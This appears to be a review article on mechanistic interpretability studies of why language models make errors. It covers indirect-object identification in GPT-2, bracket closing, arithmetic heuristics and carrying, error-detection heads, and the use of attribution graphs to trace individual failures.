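On IOI prompts, the name movers predict "Mary" by copying it from earlier in the sentence. Head 10.7 makes the model less likely to predict "Mary", as it would for any copied word, even though copying is correct here. The hedging hypothesis was partly correct. The head makes the model less overconfident, and McDougall and colleagues found that this improves its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). But the head isn't specific to IOI or to cases where the model is likely to be wrong, and McDougall and colleagues say they don't know why models develop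 such heads.

Copy suppression helps explain why disabling all three name movers barely affected the logit difference in the original study. With less copying to suppress, the negative heads reduce the correct name's logit by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery to this effect and much of the rest to the backup name movers.

The 26-head circuit includes both negative name movers, so leaving them out can't be why it misses errors. But it lacks some of their input. In the Katie example, the changed key makes the correct name easier for a negative name mover to retrieve, which helps produce the error. On other prompts, copy suppression might work against an error. For example, if the name movers have started to copy "Courtney", head 10.7 should lower the score for "Courtney".

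### When copying develops before suppression

Models can also rank the wrong name higher because they haven't yet learned to suppress it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used public checkpoints of the Pythia family of language models to follow IOI throughout training. Like Wang and colleagues, they compared the logits of the two names.

The models' accuracy started near 50%, fell sharply, and then rose to almost 100%. The 160-million-parameter model reached its lowest accuracy, 31.7%, after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Nine other runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting values had the same dip. Meanwhile, the model was getting better at predicting ordinary text, so the dip did not show in its overall training loss.

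Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the dip to heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference improved by 0.18 to 0.80 in all four models they tested. They also changed the name that the heads read at the subject's first mention, and the heads' output shifted towards the new name. This is strong evidence that the heads copy names, because a general bias against the correct answer wouldn't follow the change.

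The head that later does most to suppress the repeated name was barely involved at this stage. In the 160-million-parameter model, it gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the fully trained version of this head into the early models. In the three official models they tested, this produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement that training eventually brought.

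The early errors resemble the error about Courtney in that the model copies the subject's name because something that should counteract the copying is too weak. But the head in Pythia lowers the repeated name's logit directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small change the name movers' queries. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 training runs, but they don't assume that the circuits are the same. The results also concern a stage when the models usually chose the wrong name, so they don't show why a fully trained model still does so on fewer than 1% of prompts.

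A circuit found in a finished model can be a poor guide to earlier checkpoints. In the 160-million-parameter model, the information stored at the subject's second mention went from harmful to essential during training. When the average logit difference was at its lowest, disrupting this information raised it from −0.75 to about +0.2. At the end of training, the same intervention lowered it from +3.79 to about −0.33.

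### Predicting errors from the original circuit

A circuit that explains a model's correct answers can still help predict its errors, even if it doesn't reproduce the errors on ordinary prompts. The best evidence is the experiment in which Wang and colleagues repeated the correct name by adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the prompt.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Model prefers the subject's name |
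|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the correct name | 1.23 | 23.4% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |

In the control, shown in the last row, the extra sentence was about the subject and errors became slightly rarer, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself cause more errors. The increase came from repeating the correct name, as expected from the circuit.

The researchers used the original explanation to identify a simple change that makes errors about 33 times as common, without having to collect any errors first. This success counts against any claim that a circuit must reproduce a model's errors before it can help researchers understand them.

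However, the algorithm predicted only that there would be more errors, not how many or on which prompts. If the model simply discarded both names, it would have no answer left and we might expect it to choose at random, but it still preferred the correct name on 76.6% of the prompts.

Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain the result, but they noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second mention of the correct name as well as the second mention of the subject. This could steer the name movers away from both names. Ordinary IOI prompts never repeat the correct name, so their analysis of the circuit didn't cover this pattern. They left the circuit's behaviour on prompts that repeat the correct name for later work.

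In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the object also has much of its effect at the S-inhibition heads. The original circuit therefore included a vulnerable part of the mechanism, but accounted for only one of the things that can disrupt it. In the prompt about Sara and Courtney, only Courtney's name is repeated, so the algorithm gives no reason to expect a mistake.

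## Mechanisms that produce wrong answers in brackets and arithmetic

On IOI, researchers found the influence of the object by working out what a circuit for correct answers lacked. Three other studies looked directly at failures in closing brackets in code, doing arithmetic, and detecting incorrect sums. In many of these cases, the model already had much of what it needed to answer correctly. The studies explain the failures differently, and the strength of their evidence varies.

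### Closing brackets

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven language models unfinished lines of Python such as "print(str(str(454", which needs three closing brackets. All seven models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the task is a choice between four candidates. Every model was at least 99% accurate when the line needed one or two brackets, but many failed when it needed more:

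| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues examined the attention heads and MLP neurons that contribute directly to the final logits, rather than tracing a whole circuit. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix the model uses to produce its logits, to show how much the component raises or lowers each token's logit.

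A component counts as correct on a prompt if it gives the right token the highest score of the four bracket tokens. For example, a head that adds 0.2 to the logit for one bracket, 0.5 for two, 1.1 for three and 0.9 for four is correct on a three-bracket prompt, even though it raises the logit for four almost as much. A component's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it is correct, calculated separately for each number of brackets.

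Rai and colleagues called a component's mechanism sound if it was at least 70% accurate for at least two of the four bracket counts. This requirement is sensible because a head that always favours a single bracket would be 100% accurate on one-bracket prompts without counting anything. Few components met it. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% for only one count, six for two, and one for all four.

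That head (30.0, in the notation used for GPT-2) was almost 100% accurate for every number of brackets, while the whole model averaged 96%. Most of CodeLlama's errors were on four-bracket prompts, so the head must have favoured the right token on most of the prompts that the model got wrong. On those prompts, the rest of the model outweighed the head.

### Noisy promotion

A neuron's selectivity is limited because it can add only one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. In CodeLlama, neuron 11 of layer 19 has a vector that ranks the one-bracket token near the bottom of the vocabulary and the three- and four-bracket tokens near the top. On one-bracket prompts, the multiplier averages −1.04, which reverses the ranking and raises the correct one-bracket token. On four-bracket prompts, it averages +1.29, so the neuron raises both the correct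 four-bracket token and the incorrect three-bracket token.

Rai and colleagues call it noisy promotion when a component raises the scores of wrong answers as well as the right one. To see how common this is, they counted a token as promoted if its score from a component was at least half of that component's highest score for any token. They then calculated recall (how often a component promotes a token when it is the right one) and precision (how often the token is right when the component promotes it). A few components had high recall, but none had high precision. The model usually picks the right token because many components raise its score slightly, but many of the same components also raise the scores of wrong tokens.

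This makes interference a plausible cause of errors, because enough components favouring the wrong number of brackets could outweigh a head that favours the right number. But noisy promotion also occurs when the model is right, so its existence doesn't show that it causes the errors. It would be better to compare the support for wrong tokens on prompts the model gets right with the support on prompts it gets wrong. CodeLlama would be a good model for this, because it gets 87% of four-bracket prompts right and 13% wrong.

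### Strengthening the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues used their scores to build a repair method called RASTEER. It ranks components by how many different bracket counts they handle accurately, and then by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate prompts. It strengthens the same components on every prompt, so it doesn't require the correct number of brackets as an input.

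Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three- and four-bracket prompts, without reducing its accuracy on one- and two-bracket prompts. A constant bias towards longer bracket tokens is unlikely to explain this, because a bias large enough to correct the four-bracket prompts would probably cause errors on some of the others. The heads must therefore carry information about how many brackets are open. The repair only changed how strongly existing components contributed, so GPT-2 XL already had the capability to close these brackets but did not use it.

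The test prompts were very simple, and Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works. They also checked that it leaves general coding ability intact. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, strengthening 20 heads helped Llama 2 solve nine more and changed the totals for CodeLlama and Pythia by one each.

Strengthening even 60 heads did not enable GPT-2 small to handle four brackets. The number of accurate heads doesn't explain this failure, because GPT-2 medium also has only one head that is accurate on those prompts, and RASTEER repaired it. The best heads in the two models also had similar F1 scores. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference to "an unexplored factor", so it isn't clear whether GPT-2 small lacks the capability or has it in a form that RASTEER can't reach.

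For comparison, they also searched for circuits with activation patching, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. The four GPT-2 models answered every four-bracket prompt incorrectly, so no prompts were left and the method could not produce a circuit for that task.

The circuits for GPT-2 XL's successes on easier prompts, with one and two brackets, still helped to identify heads that could correct its failures with three and four. Rai and colleagues ranked heads by their average importance in the circuits they could find, and strengthened the highest-ranked ones instead. In models with more than a billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, this worked about as well as RASTEER.

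In smaller models, the circuit ranking was a poor guide to which heads to strengthen. Strengthening RASTEER's ten best heads brought GPT-2 medium's accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, but strengthening five more heads from the model's circuits reduced it to 4%. These five worked at earlier positions in the prompt and couldn't affect the output directly. Later components presumably depend on such heads having outputs of about the usual size, so strengthening a head can do harm even if it is important for right answers.

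### Arithmetic with many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic by combining many neurons, each of which follows a simple numerical rule. They call this a "bag of heuristics". Arithmetic has no equivalent of CodeLlama's head 30.0, a single component that nearly always has the answer.

Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so to answer 226 − 68 it has to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit. A few attention heads first copy information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the end of the prompt. From layer 16 onwards, MLP neurons at that position respond to patterns in the numbers and raise the logits of suitable answers.

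One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and makes the tokens in that range more likely. A rough estimate of the difference would be enough to activate it. Other neurons respond when a number is even, leaves a particular remainder or matches a pattern of digits. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't directly increase the likelihood of any answer, but provide information for later layers.

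Rules like these can identify an answer that no single neuron has calculated. Suppose that one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 2 to every number with 5 in the tens place:

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 168 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
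| 155 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 258 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The figures are invented, and the real model combines far more neurons. Nikankin and colleagues examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91% of them to at least one rule. They then disabled all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other prompts. This is good evidence that the model uses the rules and rarely depends on just one.

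The circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 is based on the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, so it isn't the share of prompts that the circuit gets right. If the circuit gave the correct answer, 158, a logit of 19 and 155 a logit of 20, its answer would be wrong, but the ratio would still be 0.95 (before the correction for the empty circuit). The score is also weaker evidence because the test prompts were all ones that the model got right.

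### Weak support for the right answer

Llama 3 8B correctly answers 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications in the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested. They considered whether the errors occur because the model has too few rules that apply to some prompts, or because the rules apply but give the right answer too little support.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model makes errors because too few rule neurons apply to a prompt or because the rule neurons together give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The incorrect prompts had more applicable neurons on average, which counts against the first explanation. Together, the rule neurons raised the logit of the right answer slightly more on the correct prompts, so Nikankin and colleagues concluded that weak support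 is the main reason for the errors.

Such a small difference can't establish this by itself. A slight loss of support for the right answer changes the output only if another answer has nearly as much support. In the example above, suppose the neuron for numbers ending in 8 responds at a quarter of its usual strength. The total for 158 falls from 6 to 4.5, which is still higher than the 4 for 155. But if another neuron also adds 1 to every multiple of 5, the total for 155 rises to 5 and the model answers 155. The analysis measured support for the right answer but not for the wrong answer the model gave, so it can't distinguish unusually weak support for the former from unusually strong support for the latter.

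Competition between answers might also explain why the prompts the model got wrong had more applicable neurons. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 promotes 30 wrong answers along with the right one, which is another form of noisy promotion. Additional applicable neurons could therefore promote wrong answers as much as the right one.

The difference could also reflect the kinds of arithmetic problems in each group. If the samples mixed the four operations, multiplication was probably more common among the prompts answered incorrectly, because the model is least accurate at multiplication. Multiplication may use fewer or weaker neurons even when the model gets it right. Comparing correct and incorrect multiplications of similar size would help rule this out.

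The failure analysis makes weak support a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't show how many errors weak support explains. It also leaves open whether the model could have answered these prompts correctly. The relevant rules were present, but Nikankin and colleagues didn't strengthen them to see whether the wrong answers became right.

### Correct answers inside the model

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, came closer to such a test. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The format made a large difference. Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right in code, but 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

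They identified neurons that were important in all three formats, again using only prompts that the models got right. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying no more than about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

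In these cases, the model had the capability, since it had just done the same calculation in another format. But the experiment doesn't show why it failed. The model had already computed the answer in the successful run, so the copied activations may simply have carried that answer over. The original fault could be in earlier attention heads that brought the wrong information to these neurons. The results are consistent with weak support, but also with many other faults that occur before the neurons respond.

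Other researchers have looked for the right answer in failed runs without copying anything in, by using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested probes on three-digit additions, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. In the last layers, the probes identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. They must therefore have been right on at least about 80% of Gemma's errors, even if they were perfect on the prompts it got right.

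The probes are unlikely to be finding the sum only by doing the addition themselves, because Sun and colleagues could read the two original numbers from layer 5, while the sum only became readable much later. They think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information that the model fails to decode than reading a clean copy of the answer.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result on another task. When a model had chosen the wrong value from a set of candidates, a probe still identified the correct one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. Such results show that a probe can find information about the right answer, but not that the model has any mechanism for using it.

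### Errors in carrying

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain errors in long additions more specifically. They asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum one digit at a time from the left, so it has to work out what to carry into a column before it has written the columns to the right.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, which together are worth 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the unrounded value as a continuous quantity, with some error, and then converts it to a whole number. If the true value were 1.98 and the estimate 2.03, the model would carry 2 instead of 1, and the digit would be one too high.

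On this account, the model usually adds the digits in each column correctly and goes wrong when the carry is near a threshold. The internal vectors support this, because those for wrong answers tend to fall in the gaps between the clusters for neighbouring digits, and the vectors shift gradually as the quantity to be carried increases. A vector near the boundary between two digits could also explain why probes can recover the right answer when the model gives the wrong one.

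*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that many of these mistakes fit a simple rule in which the model has the same chance of making an error at each close carry, regardless of what happened at the others. If that chance were 2%, about 26% of sums with 15 close carries would have at least one error. Some models fit this pattern well, although several made fewer mistakes at the last close carry.

This explanation and the one by Nikankin and colleagues don't necessarily conflict. Llama 3 produces a whole three-digit answer as one token, so it never needs a separate carry for each digit it writes. But the carrying explanation predicts which prompts will be difficult and what the wrong digit will be, while lower total support doesn't predict what the wrong answer will be.

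Neither the coin-flip rule nor the idea of a noisy estimate fully explains an individual error. A model that always picks its most probable token normally gives the same answer to the same prompt, so "noise" here refers to differences between prompts that the theory doesn't cover. A circuit that omits these differences could make errors as often as the model does, but on different sums.

### Computing a sum without checking it

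Models can also do a sum correctly but fail to detect an error in a worked solution to it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four small models using word problems, such as one in which Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. Each prompt includes a worked solution, which the model has to classify as valid or invalid.

An error can appear in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples") or in both ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). The models were much worse at detecting the error when it was in both places:

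| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

A model scored on a pair of prompts only if it rejected the flawed solution and accepted the correct one, so it couldn't do well by calling everything invalid. All four models got 100% when they had to complete the sums themselves, so they could add 5 and 8 but didn't use the result to check the solution.

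Bertolazzi and colleagues had expected this weakness because of the circuits they found for detecting errors that appear in only one place. These circuits contain what they call consistency heads. At the final answer, these heads attend strongly to the digits of the sum's result when they match the digits of the answer. If the result is given as 16 and the answer as 13, only the first digits match, but if both are given as 16, both digits match even though the sum is wrong.

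To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5 1.5B on solutions with the same error in both places. They replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The model became much better at rejecting these solutions. The other three models also improved when the researchers patched their consistency heads.

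However, they also multiplied the replaced attention weights by 3.1 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so this made the signal much stronger than usual. The experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but exaggerates how much influence they have in normal use.

### Why the check misses the result

The models check for consistency in their middle layers but mostly compute the sum in higher ones. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, the six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, but a probe can read the correct result reliably only in higher layers. An attention head can use only the output of earlier layers, even when it looks back at a previous word, so the consistency heads can't use a result from higher layers.

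Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore added the missing connection by hand. They took the model's internal vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated result and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. In "5 + 8 = 16", this means adding the vector from "1" at "6". By layer 22, the model is computing its prediction for the digit after "1", which should be 3. Presumably the vector carries that information to the early layers, where it can conflict with the 6.

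With this change, Qwen-2.5 1.5B's accuracy on errors in both places rose by around 81 percentage points, from about 12%. Its accuracy on errors in the sum alone did not fall markedly. This is good evidence that the model can use the information when it arrives early enough. A control that added the vector from a different sum would strengthen this evidence by showing whether the correct value matters or whether any added signal about a number would help.

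Among the other models, Qwen-2.5-Math and Phi-3 also improved greatly, but Llama improved less. Probes could read the correct result with moderate accuracy from the middle layers of both Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5-Math. This might help explain why Phi-3 detected the most errors of this kind, but Qwen-2.5-Math still detected the fewest. Having the result early enough is evidently not sufficient if the checking heads don't use it.

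### What a repair shows about the cause

Zhang and colleagues cite the studies of arithmetic rules and consistency heads as mechanistic accounts of specific failures. But those studies didn't test whether their circuits give the same wrong answer as the model on each prompt. Whether a circuit found from the model's correct answers could reproduce its wrong ones depends partly on where the fault is in the model.

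With brackets, the suspected fault is in components that support the wrong token, and a search that rewards correct answers would tend to leave out these components. In the arithmetic study, the neurons that give too little support are already in the circuit, so the circuit might reproduce some errors if someone tested it on them. The circuits for detecting errors in a solution contain the heads that miss errors appearing in both places, which is why Bertolazzi and colleagues could predict a failure from circuits they had found using only successes.

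The success of these repairs doesn't show whether an error came from interference or weak support. Suppose that reliable heads normally add 4 to the right answer's logit, and other components add 3 to a wrong answer's. The model could err because the other components add 5 instead (interference) or because the reliable heads add only 2 (weak support). Doubling the reliable heads' output corrects the error in both cases, giving 8 against 5 in the first and 4 against 3 in the second.

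Rai and colleagues strengthened two non-overlapping sets of four heads in Pythia, and strengthening either set alone raised accuracy on four-bracket prompts to about 100%. Both sets evidently contain useful information, but it would be odd to conclude that the original errors happened because each set was too weak.

RASTEER also improved arithmetic, but very unevenly. Strengthening 30 heads raised Pythia's accuracy on multiplication from 14.4% to 34.7%. Llama 3 8B improved by 6 points on multiplication, 2 on addition and only 0.1 on subtraction, while GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture rather than adjustments to a trained model's activations. Llama 3's small gains are consistent with this, but RASTEER strengthened attention heads here, not the MLP neurons that apply the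 rules.

To show that interference caused the bracket errors, researchers would need to weaken the components that support the wrong token and check whether the model then predicts the right one. Rai and colleagues don't report such a test. Researchers could also copy the suspected interference into a run where the model answers correctly and check whether it produces the same wrong number of brackets. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on IOI with the changed inhibition signal.

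## Tracing individual failures with attribution graphs

Researchers usually build a circuit for a task by finding the components that matter on average across many prompts, then check whether it explains a particular answer. They can also start with one prompt and trace what produced the model's answer, whether right or wrong. They can investigate why GPT-2 small wrongly ranked Courtney above Sara in the same way as why it correctly ranked Mary above John.

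Researchers usually trace an individual failure with an attribution graph, which maps the internal features that contributed to one output on one prompt. They can use these graphs to distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but so far the graphs have been much less useful for showing what caused a particular mistake.

### How to build an attribution graph

MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a substitute for each MLP, called a transcoder, which takes the same input and learns to produce the same output. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLP's neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as multiplication. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026)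 trained transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features per layer, of which at most 128 could be active at once.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, set out the mathematics. If an MLP has input x and output m, the transcoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature activations, σ is a function that sets most of them to zero, and m̂ is the transcoder's estimate of m. The estimate is never perfect, and its error is e = m − m̂.

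To build a graph for one prompt, researchers then take these steps:

1. Run the model and record its attention weights, the factors by which it rescales its vectors, and the error e for every MLP.
2. Replace each MLP's output with m̂ + e, which is exactly the original output.
3. Hold the attention weights, scaling factors and errors fixed. The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from tokens, errors and earlier features.
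4. Draw an edge for each contribution. If a feature has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of a later feature, the edge between them has a weight of 2.
5. Remove the parts that have little influence on the output. Zhao and colleagues kept enough nodes and edges to account for about 80% of the total influence.

### What the graph leaves out

The errors appear in the graph as separate nodes. They can influence later features, but nothing in the graph explains their values. If a wrong answer depends mainly on an error node, the researcher can't trace it back past that node.

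He and colleagues measure this by dividing the total influence of the error nodes by that of the features. They treat a high ratio as a sign that the model's reasoning is fragile. But it could also mean that the transcoder imitates the MLP poorly on that kind of text, which would be a fault in the tool.

Because the graph takes the attention weights as given, it can show that a head copied "Courtney", but it also leaves out why the head attended to Courtney instead of Sara. This is a serious gap on IOI, because the object in the sentence seems to change the answer mostly by altering where heads attend. The graph could therefore miss much of what Zhang and colleagues found by patching.

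### Telling wrong steps from right ones

Zhao and colleagues tested whether graphs of faulty reasoning differ from graphs of correct reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false") and school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They divided each solution into steps and discarded everything after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct.

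For each remaining step, they built a graph and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strong they were and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. He and colleagues used the same approach for code, with one graph for each line that Gemma-2 2B wrote.

Both studies report AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the best result from methods that use the model's output probabilities or its raw internal vectors.

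| Study | Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Boolean expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |
| He and colleagues | Python | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| He and colleagues | Java | 68.1% | 57.5% |
| He and colleagues | C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% |

So the graphs contain information about errors that simpler methods miss. But even the arithmetic classifier would be hard to use in practice, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong. To catch 95% of the errors, it would also have to flag 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms.

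The labels are also less certain for some tasks. For arithmetic and Boolean expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps that a larger language model and a computer program labeled the same way. They had no such program for the word problems, so they used only the larger model's labels. He and colleagues had GPT-4o label each line of code and didn't run tests, so their classifier learned to predict which lines GPT-4o would label wrong.

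A classifier trained on one task mostly doesn't work on another, which suggests that errors don't share a common signature across tasks. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, and the one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.4%, which is worse than guessing. Transfer between programming languages was better but still weak. For example, the Python classifier scored 62.2% on Java.

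The two studies even differ in how the groups overlap. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider spread of correct steps. In the later study, He and colleagues describe the reverse, with correct lines clustered inside the wider spread of wrong ones. They call their result consistent with the earlier one, but the pattern seems more likely to depend on the task, the model or how the researchers chose their examples.

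### Difficulty or cause

A classifier might detect difficult steps instead of faulty computation. Multiplying −9 by 54 probably activates different features from adding 5 and 9, and the model is also more likely to get the multiplication wrong. The classifier could then predict errors fairly well even if the graphs for right and wrong answers to equally hard problems looked the same.

Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by testing expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately. The graph classifier clearly outperformed the other methods at each length, so expression length can't explain its success. But steps within an expression also vary in difficulty. Comparing wrong steps with correct ones that had similar margins, as Zhang and colleagues did for circuits, would be more convincing.

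Zhao and colleagues built their main graphs at the last token of each step, when any mistake was already in the text, so the graphs may show how the model processes a false statement rather than how it came to write one. When they used the last token before the step, AUROC fell from 92.5% to 86.0% on arithmetic and hardly changed on word problems. Some of the signal therefore exists before the mistake, although it could reflect difficulty rather than the coming mistake.

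Most of the signal also doesn't seem to come from the shape of the graph. On arithmetic, leaving out the measures of how nodes were connected lowered AUROC by only 1.6 points, while leaving out the measures of individual nodes' activity and influence lowered it by 4.2. The word "structural", which both studies use for their signatures of error, is therefore a little misleading.

### Correcting a single mistake

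The feature linked to failures on prompts about keys showed that a feature can predict errors well without causing them. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried changing features they had identified using their graphs.

In one case, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7 first. The graph contained a highly active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected the model's answer to −(5 + (4 × 9)) from −42 to −41 by strengthening a multiplication feature.

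These experiments show that the features can change the answer. But a multiplication feature in the last layer is very close to the output, so removing it may just make the model less likely to write a multiplication, regardless of why it multiplied too early. Removing the feature resembles adding a constant bias to one answer's logit, the control that Zhang and colleagues used. A good test would be to remove the same feature on many expressions and count how many correct multiplications become wrong.

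He and colleagues also describe one correction in detail. Gemma wrote a binary search containing the line "high = mid", which can make the program loop forever. Suppressing one feature changed the line to "high = mid - 1". They interpret the feature as a "greedy matching" heuristic. There are too few cases to tell how often this kind of repair works or whether the same feature causes other errors.

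### Ignoring the question

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied why models that answer questions using retrieved documents often give wrong answers even when the documents contain the right one. For each of three question sets, they built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B. They combined the features at each token so that the graphs show which tokens influenced which.

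The graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on any single token. A classifier trained on half of the graphs and tested on the other half was on average 11.53% more accurate than the model's own judgment of whether its answer was right. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers makes the accuracy easier to interpret, but the questions in the two groups may still differ in difficulty.

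Guo and colleagues then examined 667 questions whose documents included both useful and irrelevant passages. When the model was right, more of the influence passed between tokens within the question, whereas when it was wrong, more passed directly from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. They concluded that the model was matching surface details before it had properly processed the question.

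They tested a remedy based on this explanation. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers.

This supports their account more than a single corrected example would. But they tested the remedy on the same 667 questions they had used to find the pattern, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. More than a third of the answers were still wrong. Also, making the model favor the question in general might help even when neglecting the question didn't cause the error.

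### Failures on standard benchmarks

Many failures can't be reduced to a single wrong token. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, which test instruction following (IFEval), long tasks with software tools (GAIA2), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus).

For each failure, they looked for the first token that took the answer off course and for an alternative that would have put it right. They then traced the difference between the two logits:

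Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the better token

They found a usable pair for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics but only 17% to 21% on the other benchmarks. The usual obstacle was that no single replacement led the model to a correct answer. This ruled out about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. Any conclusion about the remaining cases therefore applies to an unusually simple kind of failure. (The paper is also inconsistent about how many cases remained. Its percentages imply about 145 for the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, but an appendix counts 57.)

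Tan and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation instead of transcoders, which require a lot of compute to train and are hard to apply to long prompts. The method starts with Δ and divides it among the model's internal vectors, working backwards one layer at a time until it reaches the input. It works on the original model, but each node in the resulting graph is a whole vector rather than a readable feature.

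Outside mathematics, the input alone seemed to explain most of the usable cases. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to something relevant. In one example, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest model soon used a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction counted against this choice in a larger model but not in the smallest one.

Many of the mathematics errors remained unexplained even with the full graph. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175²⁰ is approximately 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. To explain this error, researchers would need to know how the model estimated the power, and a graph of whole vectors is too coarse to show that.

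Tan and colleagues also checked whether the tokens they had identified mattered. In 60 cases, they hid the most influential tokens until the model stopped choosing its original wrong token. This worked every time and required hiding an average of only 1.7 tokens. The result is good evidence that the method finds influential tokens, but it doesn't show that hiding them corrects the error, because the model could have switched to another wrong answer.

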